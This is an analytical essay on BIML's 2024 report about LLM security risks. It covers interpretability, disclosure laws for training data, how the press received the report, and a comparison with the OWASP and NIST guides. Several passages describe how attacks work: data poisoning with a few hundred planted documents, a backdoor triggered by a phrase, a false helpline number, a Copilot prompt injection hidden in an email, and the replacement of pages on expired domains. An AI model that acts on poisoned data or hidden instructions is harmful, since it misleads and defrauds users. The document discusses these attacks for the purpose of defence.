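In their essay, McGraw and colleagues argue that a list of training data would not explain how a model works, because the individual parameters of a model built with as many inputs as possible "have an effect but have no meaning." They say such a model may still be useful for controlling something.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, have given some reason to doubt this pessimism. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when one of the company's models wrote a rhyming couplet, it often chose the rhyming word before it wrote the line. An IBM article objects to the label "black box" because researchers can see inside an LLM, but it also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitting that developers do not understand how their own systems work.

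Better interpretability would mainly help vendors and people who use open models, not companies that rent a model, because the methods generally need access to the weights. Even with that access, a researcher might find the part of a network that produces a false helpline number and still not know who planted it. A complete list of training sources might include the fraudster's website, but it would not show whether the model had learned anything from it. In the Anthropic audit, the successful teams had information about both the model's internals and its training data.

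### Regulating models or regulating uses

BIML's report, in a passage quoted by Dark Reading, calls it "folly" to control how people use LLMs without controlling how vendors design and build them. The reasoning is that a flaw in a foundation model spreads to everything built on it. If several clinics used chatbots built on the same model, a regulator might find the same flaw in each one, and none of the clinics could repair it.

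Regulators have reason to start with uses, because uses largely determine the harm. The same model can write birthday poems or decide which patients need a scan, and only the clinic knows when it is being used to choose patients. Improper use and prompt manipulation, both among BIML's top ten risks, depend heavily on what an application is for and what it is allowed to do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that the wide range of possible uses makes it harder to decide who is responsible when an AI supply chain causes harm. A sensible rule would hold each party responsible for what it can change, so the vendor would answer for the data and the clinic for relying on the model. Regulators could then address the data and the uses at the same time, and BIML gives little reason why one must come first.

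BIML's argument also supports disclosure better than it supports control over design. If the problem is that users can't see the risks, the obvious remedy is to disclose them. A regulator that also told vendors which data to use would need evidence that vendors choose badly, and would have to decide what counts as clean data. But the paperwork for disclosure would burden a small developer more than it would burden Google, so a demanding rule could strengthen the data feudalism that BIML dislikes.

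Restricting open models would be harder to justify on BIML's grounds. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to recommend restrictions on models with widely available weights and warned that a ban would limit what researchers and regulators could learn.

### The ingredients list since 2024

The European Union and California have since required part of what McGraw asked for. Under the EU's AI Act, vendors of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Vendors have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The Act lets the European Commission fine vendors from August 2026. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022.

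| What a user might ask | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Large public data sets by name, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content (less for small firms) | The sources or owners of the data sets, in a high-level summary |
| How did the vendor clean them? | Steps to remove illegal content and respect copyright opt-outs | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
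| Did the model learn from AI output? | Use of synthetic data, with details of the models that produced them | Whether development used synthetic data |
| How did the vendor decide that training was finished? | Not covered | Not covered |

The European list of domains comes closest to McGraw's label on the can, since it should show whether a vendor scraped Reddit heavily. The Act also requires vendors to give companies that build on their models some documentation of where the data came from and how it was selected, which the furniture retailer could use. California's law leaves more room for vague answers, but Elon Musk's company xAI still sued in December 2025 to block it, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets.

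Voluntary disclosure has a poor record. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project begun at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the questions changed. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

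Neither law would expose a careful attacker. In Anthropic's poisoning experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a flaw in a model. An attacker could put that many on one obscure website, which would be too small for the European list and would not show up in a Californian summary. Finding them would require the training data itself, which OLMo's developers publish but the leading vendors do not.

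## How the security and AI press received the report

Most coverage of the report appeared in the security trade press in early 2024, and nearly all of it relied on interviews with McGraw. Reporters explained his argument clearly but seldom checked it.

### What reporters tested and what they repeated

Dark Reading covered the report on the day of its release and interviewed two outside experts. Its article also described a taxonomy of attacks that the US standards agency NIST had published earlier that month. According to NIST, researchers had posted more than 5,000 papers on attacks against machine learning in two years, compared with fewer than 3,500 between 2011 and 2020.

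The article quotes neither expert on BIML's list itself, but one comment is relevant to it. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, then president of the AI security company Protect AI, said attackers usually want to trick a model, steal its intellectual property, or manipulate or extract its data, and that there are easier ways to do all three. For example, an attacker could collect the LinkedIn profiles of a company's AI engineers and then trick one of them by posing as someone else. This suggests a limitation of BIML's list, which gives no probabilities. A company could work through all 81 risks and still be exposed to the easiest attack.

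The objection has weakened since 2024, because many LLMs now read email and operate other software. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could have extracted company data by sending one email with hidden instructions for the assistant, without having to fool an engineer. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

The other expert, NIST's Apostol Vassilev, said that nearly all existing defences were "limited and incomplete" and predicted that attackers and defenders would keep trying to outdo each other. His assessment supports BIML's view that defences are weak. But Vassilev hoped for better defences and a shared vocabulary, while McGraw wanted regulation.

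Dark Reading also blurred the distinction between the vendor's decisions and how the finished model arrives at an answer. It wrote that a lack of visibility into how AI makes decisions caused more than a quarter of the risks, but that figure comes from BIML's 23 black-box risks, which concern the vendor's decisions.

Other publications repeated the mistake. The law firm Robinson+Cole published a note for chief information security officers, *CISOs New Report Outlines Risks of LLMs* (2024), on its blog, Data Privacy and Security Insider. The version in the National Law Review quotes Dark Reading's sentence as something "BIML found." According to an online digest of the Dark Reading article, the report "emphasizes" the point.

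Decipher quoted only McGraw and the report. It described BIML's work as an in-depth analysis of the architecture and data of foundation models, although BIML's main complaint was that outsiders cannot see the data. Decipher also noted that President Biden's recent executive order on AI barely addressed companies restricting access to data, and it considered regulation inevitable. President Trump revoked the order a year later.

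McGraw was also the guest on The Security Ledger's *Recursive Pollution?* (2024), a February podcast about the risks of LLMs and how organisations could protect themselves. He addressed a more academic audience in *Stacking up the LLM Risks* (McGraw, 2024), a keynote at the 2024 NDSS symposium, a leading conference on network and system security. He presented the top ten risks, then the 23 black-box risks "screaming out for regulation," and finally an overview of all 81. The invitation shows that the organisers thought the subject mattered, but it doesn't mean that reviewers had examined the findings as they would a research paper.

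The closest questioning came in March, in USENIX's *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024). Farrow had read the report, so they discussed it in detail. He said an editor should have asked for an explanation of "auto-associative predictive generators," and his questions showed how uncertain the cost figures were. But he did not challenge McGraw's claim that LLMs cannot reason, which is the most doubtful claim in the interview.

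McGraw explained the risks again on TechTarget's AI podcast. In the accompanying article, Ajao connects them with recent "egregious mistakes" by Google's models and blames the training data. Ajao may be referring to the historically inaccurate pictures that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024. Google said those happened because it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. The example still fits BIML's argument, because fine-tuning is also the vendor's decision, but a list of training data would not have revealed the problem.

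### The press release

BIML's press release makes stronger claims than the report's summary. The summary calls the work a "basic" architectural risk analysis. The release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy, calls it a "comprehensive deep dive" and says the report includes issues nobody had previously revealed in public.

The release also says that the risks "threaten election integrity and democracy." The summary, which jmason.ie reproduces, does not mention elections, and none of the top ten risks is specifically about them. The release calls generative models and LLMs "deep fake machines" that will pollute public information. This groups different technologies together, since LLMs mainly produce text, while fake voices and pictures often come from other kinds of model. The danger was real, because three days before the release, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned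 voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. But publishing an LLM's training data would not have stopped those calls.

The evidence from later in 2024 is less alarming than the release. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. The figure is only a rough guide, because Meta had an interest in a reassuring result and fact-checkers don't see everything.

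Dark Reading and Decipher left out the election warning. Ajao included it, along with McGraw's proposal for "some way of controlling the output" to keep false material from spreading. This proposal would mean regulating uses, which BIML considers less urgent.

The summary describes some risks as "hidden," which is accurate from a user's point of view. The release instead accuses vendors of hiding risks, which suggests that they know about particular dangers and conceal them. Vendors may sometimes do so, but BIML's argument about data debt implies that they often don't know what is in their data either.

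### Poisoned data in three guides

Security teams already had a better-known list of risks. OWASP, a non-profit famous for ranking web application security risks, published a Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023 and released the 2025 edition in November 2024. Both editions put prompt injection first, while BIML ranks the similar risk of prompt manipulation fifth. NIST's taxonomy, revised in March 2025, doesn't rank risks.

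| | BIML's 2024 report | OWASP's 2025 list | NIST's 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it is organised | By component, with a separate top ten | Ten ranked risks | By type of AI system and the attacker's goal |
| Where poisoned data appears | Sixth in the top ten | Fourth, as "data and model poisoning" | As several kinds of attack during training |
| Who can use the advice most directly | Designers, buyers and regulators | Teams building applications | Model developers and security researchers |

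OWASP and BIML rank the risks differently partly because OWASP concentrates on applications and BIML on what went into the model. OWASP's order was also a matter of judgement, since contributors to the first edition proposed 43 threats and voted on them. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, which the university's security team bases on OWASP's list, says that OWASP recalculates the ten risks from data on actual vulnerabilities. That is closer to how OWASP compiles its list for web applications. Still, attacks like the one on Copilot are a good reason to put prompt injection first.

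Suppose the furniture retailer's assistant has learned the false helpline number from the fraudster's planted pages and starts giving it to customers.

OWASP's advice on poisoning includes recording where data came from, vetting suppliers and checking a model's output against trusted sources. The retailer can do the last without the vendor's help. Before the assistant sends an answer, ordinary software can compare any telephone number in it with the retailer's list and block a number that doesn't match. This would stop the fraud even if nobody found the planted pages. It would not help with false statements that are harder to check, such as bad advice about repairing a cot.

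Under NIST's taxonomy, the fraud would be targeted poisoning that damages the system's integrity, meaning it makes the system give wrong answers. If the false number appeared only when a customer used a particular phrase, the attack would be a backdoor. A tester who asked for the helpline number in the usual way would discover the first attack but not the second.

NIST also discusses defences for developers. In one, the publisher of a data set provides a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each item, so that a developer who downloads a page later can tell whether someone has changed it. This works against an attacker who buys an expired web address on the data set's list and replaces the page there, but not against the furniture fraudster, whose pages were false from the beginning.

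BIML's advice starts earlier, with the design. In 2020, McGraw and colleagues told engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. Anthropic's later poisoning experiment suggests that the number of planted documents can matter more than the fraction. Under BIML's approach, a retailer that rents its model can mainly ask the vendor about its sources, and BIML wants regulators to make the vendor answer. This would not block the false number today, but it might eventually help someone find the pages, which the retailer's filter cannot do.

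BIML also covers failures that involve no attacker, such as recursive pollution, which don't fit easily into NIST's taxonomy. OWASP's 2025 list treats misinformation mainly as a problem with a model's output, while BIML traces how false claims get back into the training data.

In the USENIX interview, McGraw singled out NIST when he criticized testing with known attacks. This seems unfair to Vassilev, who did not expect any set of rules to stop every malicious prompt.

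*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, praises OWASP's list as clear and practical but notes that it does not classify attackers' techniques in detail. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list for AI agents, which includes tool misuse. The retailer would need that list if it connected the assistant to its payment system.

### Who used the work afterwards

AI researchers appear to have done little to build on or criticise the 2024 report. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (2024), which covers LLM risk assessment, is one of the few papers to discuss BIML, but it describes the 78 general risks from 2020. BIML also published a short article on the 23 black-box risks in the IEEE magazine *Computer* in April 2024.

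OWASP's list has had much more influence on research than BIML's report. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on threat modelling, calls the list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, "essential." *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM-based systems, cites OWASP's entry on poisoning and NIST's taxonomy. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) tests Meta's Llama models against the list.

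OWASP's fame is one likely reason researchers cite its list more often than BIML's report. Another is that prompt injection, OWASP's main risk, is easy to test, since a researcher can write 100 malicious prompts and count how many succeed. Designing a test for "black box opacity," one of BIML's risks, is much harder. Researchers who want to study recursive pollution, another of BIML's risks, can go directly to the work of Shumailov and colleagues, which BIML cites. The lack of citations is therefore poor evidence that BIML is wrong about the risks, though it does show that the report had little influence on research.

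Practitioners were more enthusiastic. In a 2020 *Threat Model Thursday* post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack had called BIML's first analysis "an important step" towards systematic security analysis of machine learning. In July 2024, jmason.ie credited Shostack for the link to the LLM report and recommended it as an excellent baseline for assessing LLM-based systems. RAND, a US research organisation, includes BIML in the list of abbreviations for its AI security tool, but that alone is little evidence of BIML's influence on the tool.

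The clearest practical use of BIML's work is at IriusRisk, whose software helps customers draw a system and identify threats to it. Rashid (2023) reports in *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning Systems* that the company based a library of machine learning risks on BIML's earlier framework. The library prompts designers to ask, for instance, whether a system keeps learning from its users and whether someone could extract confidential data from it. IriusRisk also included the library in the free edition of its software.

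McGraw was on IriusRisk's advisory board, as Rashid notes, so the library is not an independent endorsement, though it shows that a company can turn BIML's list into a working product. In July 2024, McGraw presented the 81 risks in a webinar for the company. IriusRisk's announcement, *Securing LLM Applications* (2024), says that modern threat modelling tools already have knowledge of these risks built in. It introduces McGraw as BIML's co-founder but does not mention his advisory role, which his biography for the NDSS keynote lists.

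In *Socks, Crocs, and AI Security*, a later podcast about data, Atkinson and Harper introduce McGraw as someone who identified 78 risks and say that 23 "of those risks" are in the vendors' black box. The 23 are actually from the later list of 81 risks.
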